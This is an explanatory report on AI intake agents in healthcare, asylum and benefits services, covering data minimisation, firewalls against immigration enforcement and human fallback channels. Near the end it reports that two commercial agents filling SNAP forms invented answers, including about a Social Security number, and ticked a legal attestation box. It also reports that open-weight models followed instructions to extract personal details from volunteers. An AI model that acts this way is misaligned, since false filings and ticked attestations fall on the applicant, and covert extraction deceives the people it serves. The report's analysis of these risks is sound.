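The largest study of a chatbot in intake comes from NHS Talking Therapies, England's free treatment programme for anxiety and depression, which accepts self-referrals. From 2021 some of its services adopted Limbic Access, a website chatbot that takes referrals. Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared 14 services that adopted it with 14 similar ones that used web forms, covering about 129,400 patients in the three months before and after each launch. This was a live deployment, but it predates current language models.

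Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the services with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others, according to *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a post on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf. The researchers reported these increases as 15% and 6%, but the first is 17.5%, because 15% comes from dividing the increase by the later total instead of the starting one. The chatbot's advantage is therefore slightly larger than the published figure.

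Referrals rose most among minority groups. Referrals of Asian and Black patients rose by 39% and 40%, compared with 8% and 4% in the comparison services. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179% but fell by 5% in the comparison services, although percentages for a small group can swing widely. Patients left 42,332 comments, and *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the researchers' own summary, attributes the greater diversity mainly to the absence of a human and to people's greater awareness that they needed treatment. The services were not randomly chosen, so those that adopted the chatbot may also have been trying harder to reach these groups.

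The chatbot achieved this while asking for more information than usual. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments*, whose authors include some of the product's developers, explains that the chatbot adds standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and daily functioning, which the programme doesn't typically collect at referral. Asking fewer questions is therefore not always better. These patients wanted treatment and could see why a service for depression would ask about depression. But the depression questionnaire also asks about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so the service has to make sure somebody acts on a worrying answer, even one given at midnight.

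Newer trials have tested language models. In China, researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to see a specialist with or without first talking to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used it alone did as well as those who had help from staff.

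*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a 2026 review, adds that patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. By those averages, the whole process took them about 6.6 minutes instead of 4.4, although they rated communication with the specialist as easier. The specialists in the comparison group received only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have helped. The reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the questions.

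Google's conversational system AMIE has taken histories from patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the people supervising the conversations in real time never had to stop one for safety. This is encouraging for supervised use, but it doesn't show how the system would do without supervision.

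These trials measured speed, safety and satisfaction more than the choice of questions. Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* that most evaluations of medical history chatbots have neglected whether the information they collect is complete and clinically relevant. Their own test used simulated conversations. A hospital will have to test for itself whether its agent asks too little or too much.

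### Why an asylum claim has no minimum data set

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a person outside their country qualifies as a refugee if they have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Any one of these reasons is enough, as with the three alternatives for the tax reduction. But a payslip can't prove a well-founded fear, so the applicant has to tell a story and an official has to decide whether to believe it.

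Suppose a man says he fled after the police photographed him at a protest. His brother's job is irrelevant at the start of the interview, but it becomes important once the man says the police came to his brother's workplace to look for him. Because nobody could list such questions beforehand, an official can justify almost any question as a way to test the account.

Every question also gives an honest person another chance to make a mistake. In the United States, a 2005 law lets officials doubt an applicant because of an inconsistency even if it doesn't go "to the heart of the applicant's claim". Suppose an honest applicant has a 2% chance of contradicting his earlier account on each detail an official checks, independently of the others. The chance of at least one contradiction is 25% after 14 details, the average number of questions human interviewers asked in Guven and colleagues' trial,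 and 47% after 31, the AI interviewer's average.

Asylum seekers can also be disbelieved because of how their accounts compare with other people's. The Dutch immigration service uses software called Casematcher to compare new claims with past ones. Officials may think that a story closely resembling earlier claims is copied, and that one differing too much is invented. A 2024 editorial by the Helen Bamber Foundation and academic collaborators calls this a "credibility paradox", according to *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, an article from EIN, a British immigration law information service.

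European law sets some limits on how officials assess asylum claims. In 2014 the CJEU ruled in *A, B and C* that officials may not question applicants in detail about their sexual practices to test whether they are gay, or accept intimate videos as proof. It also held that an applicant doesn't lose credibility merely because he was slow to reveal his sexuality. These limits protect dignity but don't specify which facts are enough to decide a claim, so officials can still ask about anything else that might bear on the applicant's story.

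### The British tools that summarise interviews

Human officials still conduct British asylum interviews. The Home Office, the interior ministry, gives them two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat assistant that finds and summarises guidance on applicants' home countries. The tools don't interact with applicants, so they aren't intake agents, but ACS determines how an official first sees what an applicant said.

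The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two tools, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) and Asylum Policy Search (APS), between May and December 2024. Officials using ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. APS saved 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while officials wrote the decision. The officials logged their own cases, and the pilots were small, with 334 cases using ACS and 95 without it. About six of the 26 ACS users who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

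Specialists read every ACS summary in the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before any official could use them. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool. This finding covers only summaries that had passed the check, so the pilot can't show what happens when an official relies on a bad one. To keep the pilot simple, the designers also didn't have the summaries show where in the transcript each statement came from, and some officials said this limited the time they saved.

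APS reached all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. In April 2026 the minister responsible, Alex Norris, told Parliament that ACS was still in development and testing (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*), and a week later that it had become operational. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced in live use between April and July. The group, which campaigns for digital rights, estimated the total number of summaries from average caseloads because the Home Office has not published it.

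Specialists failed 22% of the 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews they checked, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second check failed it, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Open Rights Group compares the 22% with the pilot's 9%, but the two tests may differ. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's criteria for live use. A summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for understanding the case or give it a low score for consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a poor score there can't fail a summary by itself. An omission could be the worst error for an applicant whose claim depends on one detail.

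The government's main safeguard is that a person decides each claim, and Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence first. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the record. That goes a little too far, because a reader who knows the outline can read a long transcript faster without skipping any of it. But the pilot didn't test how closely officials read, and the time saving gives managers a reason to expect quicker work.

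Applicants can't help catch mistakes. In *Asylum*, a written answer of 27 April, Norris (2026) said that the Home Office does not give asylum claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants about the use of AI in their case. Illingworth writes that applicants may correct the interview record but never see the summary. The legal scholar Johari (2026) argues that ACS reconstructs an applicant's account and presents it without showing where it departs from the original. If the summary omits the visit to the brother's workplace, an official who later reads about the visit in an appeal could take it for a late invention.

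In March 2026, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the tools are likely to be unlawful, partly because applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. As far as the published record shows, no court has endorsed that opinion. Showing each applicant the summary before the decision would address much of the complaint and give the Home Office a check on every case instead of 0.3% of them.

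### Canada: software may approve but not refuse

According to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a ministerial briefing from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department's software can confirm that a straightforward visa application meets the eligibility conditions, but no system can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. An officer assesses every application that the software doesn't approve. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

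This division of labour makes sense because refusing an application correctly usually takes more facts than approving one. A mistaken automatic approval does the state some harm, but it doesn't shut out an eligible person. However, people whom the software doesn't recognise as routine may wait longer, and officers may still be suspicious of the files it doesn't approve. The rule also doesn't reduce what applicants must provide. IRCC says only that its tools collect no new personal information.

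The rule that tools do not refuse applications is a policy that Canada's immigration department (IRCC) could change, since Canadian immigration law allows electronic systems to make decisions. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, presented as a "public pledge", repeats the rule, and *Canada's immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026) reports the department's assurance that AI systems never run unsupervised. The briefing bars generative AI, the kind that writes text, from supporting decisions on applications, but it also lists summaries among the department's uses of generative AI. Britain's experience suggests that the boundary between a summary and support for a decision needs to be defined.

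### Phones and social media accounts

Officials who doubt an applicant's account can look for evidence on the applicant's phone, which holds far more information than any interview. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees used to copy data from the phones of asylum seekers who registered without passports. Software estimated where they came from using data such as the country codes of their calls and the language of their messages. An Afghan woman who had shown the office other identity papers sued. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the search was unlawful because the office had not first considered whether milder means, such as checking her papers, would be enough. European benefits offices have to pass the same necessity test.

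The British government lost a similar case. In 2020 officers searched everyone who arrived by small boat and took their phones under an unpublished Home Office policy. They also demanded PINs and threatened to prosecute anyone who refused, without the legal power to do so. The High Court ruled in March 2022 that the policy was unlawful, largely because officers lacked the legal power for it. Parliament could therefore fix the problem by legislating, and the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 has since given officers the power to search people who arrive irregularly and seize their phones.

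In the United States, the main check on what immigration agencies could ask was the budget office's review of government forms. Since 2019 the State Department has required most visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the past five years. The Department of Homeland Security tried to add similar questions to its own forms, but the budget office rejected the request in 2021 because it found that the department had not adequately shown that the answers would be useful. In 2025 the department's immigration service proposed the questions again, including on the asylum form.

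AI makes it much easier to use people's online posts against them. An immigration officer has no time to read ten years of an applicant's posts, but a language model can compare all of them with an interview transcript in minutes. It would find wrong dates and jokes that don't match what the applicant said. Officials who use a model this way would need evidence that the discrepancies it finds distinguish false claims from true ones, because an honest person with a long history online would also produce plenty of them.

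### When answers reach immigration officers

Information that people give to services unrelated to immigration enforcement can also reach immigration authorities. In 2013 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) said it did not use information from applications for health coverage to pursue civil immigration cases. But in June 2025 the federal Medicaid agency gave the Department of Homeland Security data on enrollees in several states, and in July it agreed to give ICE access to a database covering nearly 80 million people.

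Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, blocked the sharing of their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. After the agencies adopted a formal policy, he let ICE obtain basic details in December, such as addresses and dates of birth, about people in the country unlawfully. He continued to block the sharing of health information and the data of citizens and lawful residents. Applicants for emergency Medicaid may withhold their immigration status, but this protects them less than it seems to, since enrolment in a programme for people without lawful status can itself suggest that they lack it.

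In May 2025, the Department of Agriculture asked states for the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for SNAP since January 2020. The department said it wanted to prevent fraud, but states feared that immigration officers would get the data. In October, federal judge Maxine Chesney barred the department from withholding money from the states that had sued over the demand. The law governing SNAP limits the purposes for which officials may disclose applicants' information.

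ICE also asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. In May 2025 a judge in Washington had declined to block the agreement between the two agencies because tax law allows some disclosures for criminal investigations. In November another judge there, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the IRS's implementation of the agreement. The exception for criminal investigations lets the IRS disclose a person's address only if the requesting agency supplies an address for that person, and many of ICE's requests did not.

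From 2017, a formal agreement in Britain let the Home Office obtain patients' addresses from the NHS to trace people for immigration enforcement. The government largely ended the practice in 2018 after criticism from doctors and members of Parliament, without a court ruling.

None of these exchanges involved an AI agent, but if one handled intake, its records would contain more for enforcement officers to obtain, such as an applicant's remark about a cousin's expired visa that the food-aid rules did not require.

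### How fear changes enrolment

In *Inside the Refrigerator* (2014), the economist Tara Watson found that stricter federal immigration enforcement reduced Medicaid enrolment among children of non-citizens, even when the children were citizens. *Fear and the Safety Net*, by Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, studied Secure Communities, a programme that checked the fingerprints of people the police arrested against immigration records. The programme reached counties at different times, which allowed a comparison of places with and without it. Where it had begun, Hispanic households headed by citizens became less likely to take up food aid and subsidised health insurance.

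Between 2016 and 2019, the government announced and then adopted a stricter "public charge" rule, under which using some benefits could count against an application for permanent residence. The Migration Policy Institute, a think tank, found that over those years participation in Medicaid, SNAP and cash welfare fell about twice as fast among citizen children who lived with a non-citizen as among children in all-citizen households. Rising incomes could explain part of that gap, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between counties.

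These studies measured the effects of enforcement and rule changes, not of sharing application data. Data sharing could well deter people more, because applying would itself put them at risk. Many of those who stay away are entitled to the benefit, and they don't appear in a benefits office's figures because they never apply. In health care, the same fear could stop the woman with abdominal pain from telling an agent where she lives.

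### What a firewall would need

A firewall between services is a rule that keeps the information people give to get a service away from officials who would use it against them. The Council of Europe's commission against racism recommended such rules for irregular migrants in 2016. A 1986 American law contains a limited firewall. States check applicants' immigration status with the federal government to decide eligibility, but the immigration service may not use that verification system for non-criminal immigration enforcement.

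To protect people who talk to an intake agent, a firewall would need several parts:

- **A statute.** ICE's 2013 promise lasted only until the government changed its mind. A law should also protect answers given while it was in force, whatever a later legislature decides about new ones.
- **A ban on both sides.** Services must not disclose the data, and enforcement officers must not request or use it. If only the service is bound, its contractors, or the company that supplies the model, could become another way in.
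- **Coverage of everything the agent holds.** This includes audio, transcripts, notes about relatives, and addresses, which enforcement officers often want more than status.
- **Less data.** An agent can record that an applicant meets the immigration condition and discard the document. It can delete a remark about a cousin that no rule required.
- **A remedy.** People need to be able to sue, and courts need to be able to exclude evidence that officers obtained in breach of the rule.

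Holding less data matters most for American states, because a federal statute forbids them to stop their officials from sharing a person's immigration status with federal immigration authorities. Some courts have held that provision unconstitutional, but a state that never recorded the status has nothing to share, however the courts rule. HIPAA can't serve as the firewall between services and immigration enforcement, because it allows hospitals to give some information to law enforcement, for example under a court order, and doesn't cover benefits offices that run neither health insurance nor health care.

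Opponents of a firewall object that one branch of government would deliberately ignore what another knows, and that some people would escape enforcement as a result. Supporters reply that the service has the information only because people trusted it, and that people will soon stop providing it if it is used for enforcement. The evidence on enrolment supports this prediction, although it can't settle how a country should weigh enforcement against coverage. A firewall would still let a benefits office check an applicant's own status where eligibility depends on it, and investigate fraud against the programme.

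Until such a law exists, an agent must not reassure people with promises its deployer can't keep. An applicant who asks, "Will immigration see this?" needs a true answer, which lawyers should write and update whenever a court ruling changes it. In some places that answer will persuade her to stop applying, and an agent that made up a more comforting answer would be getting her address by deception.

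## How can an agent be kept from asking too much?

A firewall controls who can use an answer once a service has it. Other safeguards can stop the service from getting the answer, and a deployer can build most of them with existing technology. The easiest to add is an instruction telling the model to collect only what it needs, but in the laboratory tests, models given such instructions often still collected most of the excess information. Limits are more reliable in parts of the system that the language model doesn't control, such as the database query and the program that decides when to stop asking.

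### A list of permitted questions

A deployer can list every fact the eligibility rules use, along with the rule that uses it. The agent may word its questions as it likes, but each one must ask for a fact on the list, and a separate program checks this before the applicant sees the question.

The *SNAP Work Rules Prescreener*, a questionnaire from Connecticut's Department of Social Services, could supply questions for such a list. It helps people find out whether they must work, train or volunteer to keep their food aid. Among other things, it asks whether they live with a child under 14, are pregnant, are physically or mentally unable to work, or are in a drug or alcohol treatment programme. These questions belong on the list because a "yes" can exempt someone. But one exemption is enough, so the agent also needs a rule for when to stop. Once it knows that a woman lives with her nine-year-old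 son, asking her about pregnancy or drug treatment is over-collection.

The list takes staff time to write and to keep current. Until 2025 parents were exempt if their child was under 18, so an agent with an outdated list would wrongly tell parents of teenagers that they were still exempt. A list can also be too narrow. Someone with an unusual household may have a relevant fact that the list leaves out, and she needs a way to raise it with a person.

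The list fails if the deployer copies an old form's unnecessary questions into it, or adds an item such as "other relevant circumstances", which permits any question. Nobody can write the list without knowing which rules the system applies. Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Such an agency can't show an applicant which rule a question serves.

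### Let the model interpret and the rules decide

Suppose an applicant tells the agent, "I make about three hundred a week, less when the bakery's slow." A language model can turn this into weekly pay of $300 without judging whether she qualifies. An ordinary program then applies SNAP's rule, multiplying weekly pay by 4.3 to get a monthly amount of $1,290 and comparing that with the income limit.

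The program should allow three values for each condition: true, false and unknown. If the known facts don't settle the case, the result is also unknown, and somebody has to find out more. Many programs have only two values and store a blank as "no", so an unanswered question becomes a finding that the person doesn't qualify, although no official made that finding.

The model can still misunderstand people when the two jobs are separated. The applicant may have meant her take-home pay, while SNAP starts from pay before tax. The agent should read the figure back to her in SNAP's terms ("$300 a week before tax?") and let her correct it. This adds a short question for each important fact. For rules that need judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job, the program can only pass her explanation to an official, preferably in her own words.

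### Tools that return one field

The agent's lookup tools need limits as well. If the payroll tool can return only one month's pay and the dates it covers, the model can't collect more than that from the file, even if it misjudges what is relevant.

Some older databases can return only the whole record, so the deployer can put a filter between the database and the agent. Kochar and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One, AirGapAgent, uses a separate "data minimizer" to give the agent only the data the task requires. The other uses interceptors, control points that can observe, filter or change the traffic between an agent and its tools. The agency still receives the whole record, but the agent doesn't, and the deployer can immediately discard the data the agent doesn't need.

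Most of the expense falls on whoever holds the data, since they have to build the narrower query. The limit fails if the agent also has a broader tool for when the narrow one is down, because agents tend to use it. During an outage, a case that can't wait should go to a person. A single field can also mislead, as Michigan's quarterly wage totals did, so the agent should show the applicant what it found.

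### A reason for every question, and nothing extra in the file

Each fact on the list should come with a fixed text, written by lawyers rather than the model, that tells the applicant why the agency needs the fact, whether she has to provide it and what happens if she doesn't. This keeps the agent from making false threats about optional questions. Reading the full text before every question would be tedious, so the agent could read it only for sensitive or optional questions and give it on request for the rest. Each "required" label should cite a rule, because the text won't protect applicants if the agency labels everything required.

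People will still volunteer information the agent didn't ask for. After each reply, the agent can extract the facts on the list, show the applicant what it is about to save, and delete the rest. If an applicant mentions that her husband threatens her, the agent can offer her a helpline number without putting the remark in her file.

Deletion can hurt applicants too. Someone who told the agent in May that she had lost her job may need to prove in August that she told it, when the agency accuses her of not reporting the loss. She should be able to keep a copy of the conversation and ask the agency to keep one. Auditors also need some record of what the agent asked, though not necessarily of every answer. The most common technical failure is likely to be a copy that nobody remembers to delete, such as an audio recording, a backup or the model supplier's own log, so the contract with the supplier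 has to cover all of these.

### One application with and without the limits

Maria, an invented applicant for food aid, is 34, works part-time in a bakery and lives with her nine-year-old son. Her brother sleeps on the sofa some weeks, buys and cooks his own food, and has an expired visa. Her hours fell in the spring, when she was depressed. The table shows how two agents that use the same language model handle her application.

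| Stage | Agent without limits | Agent with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Asks her to describe everyone at home; saves her brother's name and his expired visa | Asks who buys and cooks food with her; saves Maria and her son, and deletes her remark about the visa |
| Work rules | Goes through every possible exemption; saves her depression and that she isn't pregnant | Asks nothing, because her son's age already exempts her |
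| Income | Opens her payroll file, with every employer since 2016 | Fetches last month's pay, shows her the figure and asks whether it is still right |
| Rent | Asks for three months of bank statements | Asks for a lease or a letter from her landlord |
| She hesitates | Tells her that it needs the answer before it can continue | Tells her whether she has to answer and what happens if she doesn't |

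Both agents arrive at the same benefit. The first also creates a file that immigration officers could use to find her brother and where any caseworker could read about her depression.

The second agent still asks whether the brother shares meals with Maria and her son. If he did, his income could count, and the agent would have to ask about it. Maria could lie about the meals. The second agent doesn't have her bank statements, where it might have noticed his payments to her, so the agency would have to rely on checking a sample of cases. The second agent never hears about Maria's depression, so it can't tell her about a counselling service. To make up for this, it could end the interview by asking whether she would like to hear about other kinds of help and letting her choose the subject.

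### Proving a fact without showing the document

Maria's lease shows more than her rent, and a birth certificate shows more than a child's age. A digital credential can avoid this extra disclosure. It is a set of facts that an issuer, such as a population register, signs electronically and the person stores on her phone.

In one common design, the issuer adds a random number to each fact, converts the two into a short code that nobody can reverse, and signs the list of codes. When an office asks for one fact, the phone sends that fact with its random number. The office recomputes the code and checks that it is on the signed list. If it is, the issuer has vouched for the fact, and the office learns nothing from the other codes. Without the random numbers, an office could work out a hidden fact by computing the code for every likely value.

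A phone can reveal a fact only in the form the issuer signed. If the tax office signed an exact income, the benefits office sees that figure unless the tax office also signed a separate statement such as "below $30,000". A zero-knowledge proof, a more advanced cryptographic method, can show that a signed figure is under a limit without revealing it. The signed list also looks the same each time the person uses it, so two offices could compare their copies and recognise her. Issuers can reduce that risk by giving her many single-use copies.

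### The EU wallet and its registration rule

The European Union is developing a phone app called the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which each member state must offer. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), a service that wants data from wallets must register in advance which data it will request and for what purpose, and it may not request anything else. No such rule applies to intake agents. If one did, a benefits office would have to decide what data its agent needs before using it with applicants.

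The rule that companies may request only the data they have registered for has been hard to enforce. *EUDI wallet*, a 2024 article from the German digital rights site Netzpolitik, reported criticism that the wallet's technical specifications contained nothing to stop a company from requesting more. Later EU rules on registration, published on EUR-Lex, encourage member states to let the wallet tell its user when a service asks for too much. They also provide that registrars should be able to suspend or cancel a service's registration without notice if they have reason to.

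Germany's wallet design has become less strict about excessive requests. In an earlier version, described in the interior ministry's (BMI) *Wallet-Relying Party Authentication*, the wallet ended the exchange if a service requested more than it had declared. A later version, described in BMI's *Wallet Relying Party Authentication*, still forbids such requests, but the wallet flags them to the user instead of ending the exchange. A warning suits someone buying a train ticket, who can complain or use another site. Someone who needs a benefit will probably share the data anyway, so for essential services the wallet should block the request.

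According to June 2026 slides published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, every service that registers is listed in a public register with the data it may request, but each member state can choose whether to issue the certificate that carries this information to the wallet. Without the certificate, a wallet would have to look up the service to notice an excessive request.

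Registration also doesn't ensure that a request is necessary. An office that registered too many items could ask for all of them without triggering a warning. The wallet can't control what an agent asks in the chat, so the agent could accept a minimal proof of age from the wallet and then ask for the applicant's passport number.

The wallet will not be widely available by its deadline of 24 December 2026. In September, *EU digital wallet* (Euronews, 2026) reported that only three of the 27 member states had delivered one. On 2 December, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026) quoted a Latvian official who expected practically no country to meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Germany will launch its wallet, "d-you", on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners (Liang, *Germany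 unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026). Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the system could make Europeans easier to track (Euronews, *One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026).

Using the wallet is also voluntary, and people can still identify themselves in other ways, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, the Estonian state's information technology authority. This protects people without a smartphone, but if they have to hand over the whole document instead, they will give up more data than wallet users do.

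### Rules set by the model's developer

Most deployers build their agents on a model that another company trained, and that company may have its own rules about how its model treats users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows deployers, which it calls operators, to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should refuse to take part in illegal action against users, such as unauthorised data collection or privacy violations. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, likewise puts OpenAI's own limits above the instructions of developers who build on its models.

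Such rules could stop a contractor that told its agent to trick a mother into giving the father's address. They do much less to prevent ordinary unnecessary questions. These often break no law, and when one does, the model would need to know the state's rules to notice. The constitution also tells Claude to follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, and a benefits agency can nearly always offer one, such as preventing fraud.

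A refusal can harm the applicant if it leaves her application stuck halfway, so the deployer needs to send such cases to a person. Developers' rules also bind only the deployers who choose their models. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, open-weight Llama and Mistral models followed instructions to extract personal details from volunteers, and a deployer can run models like these on its own computers.

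### "I don't know" and "I'd rather not say"

An agent should accept both of these answers but respond to them differently. Someone who doesn't know her exact pay needs another way to establish it, such as a lookup or a call to her employer. Someone who would rather not say may not want to explain why, either. If the question is optional, the agent should move on and record only that she skipped it. If the agency needs the answer, the agent should explain again why it is needed, offer another form of proof and, if she still declines, pass the case to an official.

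Neither answer should lead to an automatic denial, and neither should silence. The agency can't pay people without establishing that they qualify, so some of these cases will eventually end in denial. But an official should make that decision after trying to reach the person, and the notice should name the missing fact. This takes staff time, some of which will go to applicants who are hiding something. The safeguard will fail unnoticed if staff have a target for closing old cases, as Indiana's call-centre workers did, because recording a refusal is the quickest way to close one.

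People also need time to correct mistakes without starting over. Propel, an American company whose app helps people manage their benefits, explains in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that someone who reapplies after her food aid stops restarts a 30-day processing period. She can lose up to an extra month of aid when sending a missing payslip or signing a form might have been enough. Propel's guide to official letters, *Using AI for SNAP notices*, lists what people should be told, including the specific reason for a denial, the documents the agency wants and how to reschedule a missed interview.

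Under federal SNAP rules, a household that appeals promptly against a cut can usually keep its benefits at the old level until the decision or the end of its current approval period. It may have to repay the extra money if it loses, which deters some people with good cases. New applicants have no benefits to keep while they appeal, so a quick correction helps them more than a right of appeal.

### When the human channel exists only on paper

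All these safeguards eventually send the hard cases to a person, so they depend on somebody answering. Missouri is the best-documented example of what happens when nobody does. Under a federal waiver, the state told SNAP applicants to ring a call centre instead of scheduling their interviews, and denied those who had not completed one within 30 days. Nearly half of Missouri's denials were procedural. Some plaintiffs in *Holmes v. Knodell* had called ten to twenty times without getting through, and in 2024 a federal court found that the system violated their right to due process.

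*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) analyses call-centre records from the case, covering September 2021 to December 2023. The centres used human staff, not AI agents. At one of them, 52 people faced about 2,930 calls a day, and each answered call lasted about 22 minutes. If all 52 worked without a break for the nine hours the lines were open, they could answer about 1,280 calls, or 44% of the total. Callers who got through had typically waited almost two hours.

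The researchers estimate that about 620 of those 2,930 calls came from new applicants, and that the rest came from people calling back after hanging up, following up on a document or renewing. Standard formulas for staffing a call centre assume that customers who hang up won't call again, so a long queue partly clears as people give up. But applicants for food aid have nowhere else to go, so they call back that afternoon or the next week and make the queue longer.

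The researchers' model therefore divides callers who hang up into those who give up, those who call back within hours and those who call back days later. It also returns successful applicants to the queue when they have to renew. That call centre would need 125 staff to bring the average wait below one minute according to the standard formula, but 194 according to the new model. An agency that relied on the standard formula could more than double its staff and still have a queue.

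Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more people. According to the model, the state could get waits below two minutes with no new staff if it cut call length by 75% or had people renew once a year instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, cutting call length by half would be enough. These figures are rough because the records didn't show who was calling back, and the researchers had to assume how soon people call back. They recommend the model more for comparing options than for exact predictions.

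An AI agent could shorten the calls by collecting documents beforehand, but every case it hands to staff joins the same queue. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 conversations a day and passes 200 of them to staff, for 22 minutes each. That is about 73 hours of work a day, or eight people on the phone for nine hours each without a break. Unless the agency adds staff, applicants who press the agent's "speak to a person" button will wait in that queue.

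A deployer can check whether its human channel works by measuring how many people reach an official on the first attempt and how many never do. The average waiting time can be misleadingly low because it counts people who hung up after five minutes as short waits. At the same Missouri call centre, the average wait was 39 minutes across all callers but almost two hours for those who got an answer. The agency should also stop the 30-day clock for anyone who has asked for a person and is still waiting. An agent could book a call back and record each request, so that the applicant has proof that she tried.

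### Agents that work for the applicant

An applicant can also use her own AI agent, which could read the rules, skip optional questions and tell her when an office asks for too much. In April 2026, Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* described an informal test of two general-purpose products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on the online SNAP forms of California and Florida. The tester used an invented applicant and submitted nothing.

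Both agents found the right website and started the application, but neither finished within an hour without help. The tester had given them a phone number with too many digits. Both cut it to ten digits and carried on, although Claude had noticed the error. When they lacked a fact, they usually guessed. In the field for a Social Security number, ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked the box confirming that she had read the legal statement.

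The agents were reluctant to handle sensitive data and entered false statements instead. On a real application, the applicant would have been responsible for those statements. Leaving the answers blank would have been safer, since a name, an address and a signature are enough to file.

An earlier attempt at automation went worse. In 2015 the tax software company Intuit began submitting SNAP applications for its customers by fax, naming itself as their authorised representative. States received forms full of stray symbols, the federal government issued emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the service down by 30 January. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* uses this failure to argue that agents should act as assisters, who explain and prepare but take no legal responsibility, as SNAP outreach workers do. It proposes four principles:

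1. The application should show that an AI agent helped with it, and governments should track how such cases turn out.
2. The agent should never sign, or tick a legal statement, unless the user has also seen the full text.
3. Users should always be able to get into their own accounts, and to withdraw the agent's access without losing control of their case.
4. Users should have the chance to review anything that could affect their eligibility or the amount.

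The fourth principle would have caught the invented answers about Social Security numbers. It also allows for restraint. Propel notes that many SNAP forms contain questions that don't affect eligibility, and users may reasonably want to skip them. One risk of the first principle is that an agency that can identify AI-assisted applications can also treat them with more suspicion, which is a good reason to publish the outcomes.

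Propel has also tested narrower tools. One helps people report only the changes that SNAP requires between renewals, because unnecessary reports create work for the state, according to Propel's *Using AI tools to help SNAP recipients navigate simplified reporting*. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes live tests with people whose benefits had stopped. One user switched to Haitian Creole, and the model continued in Creole. The tests were small enough that staff could handle by hand any case that needed a person. A service with millions of users could not rely on staff in that way.

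Government websites are also hard for agents to use. *RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), tested how well AI systems could describe public services in 166 countries and how well agents could reach the official page for a birth certificate or passport. In every country, the systems scored higher on describing services than on reaching the official pages.

### More applications, more friction

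If agents make applying easy, agencies will get more applications. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service. Nine concerned benefits and social protection. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The collection can't show that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT existed.

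Governments can expand their capacity or discourage people from applying, and discouraging them is much faster. In 14 of the 84 cases they had already added friction, for example by restricting access. Other options include fees, limits on the number of requests and compulsory appointments in person. Fees for welfare applications are illegal in many places, but an agency could still block automated visitors from its website or close its online form. Such measures most deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. They would also shut out someone who uses an agent because she can't manage the form alone.

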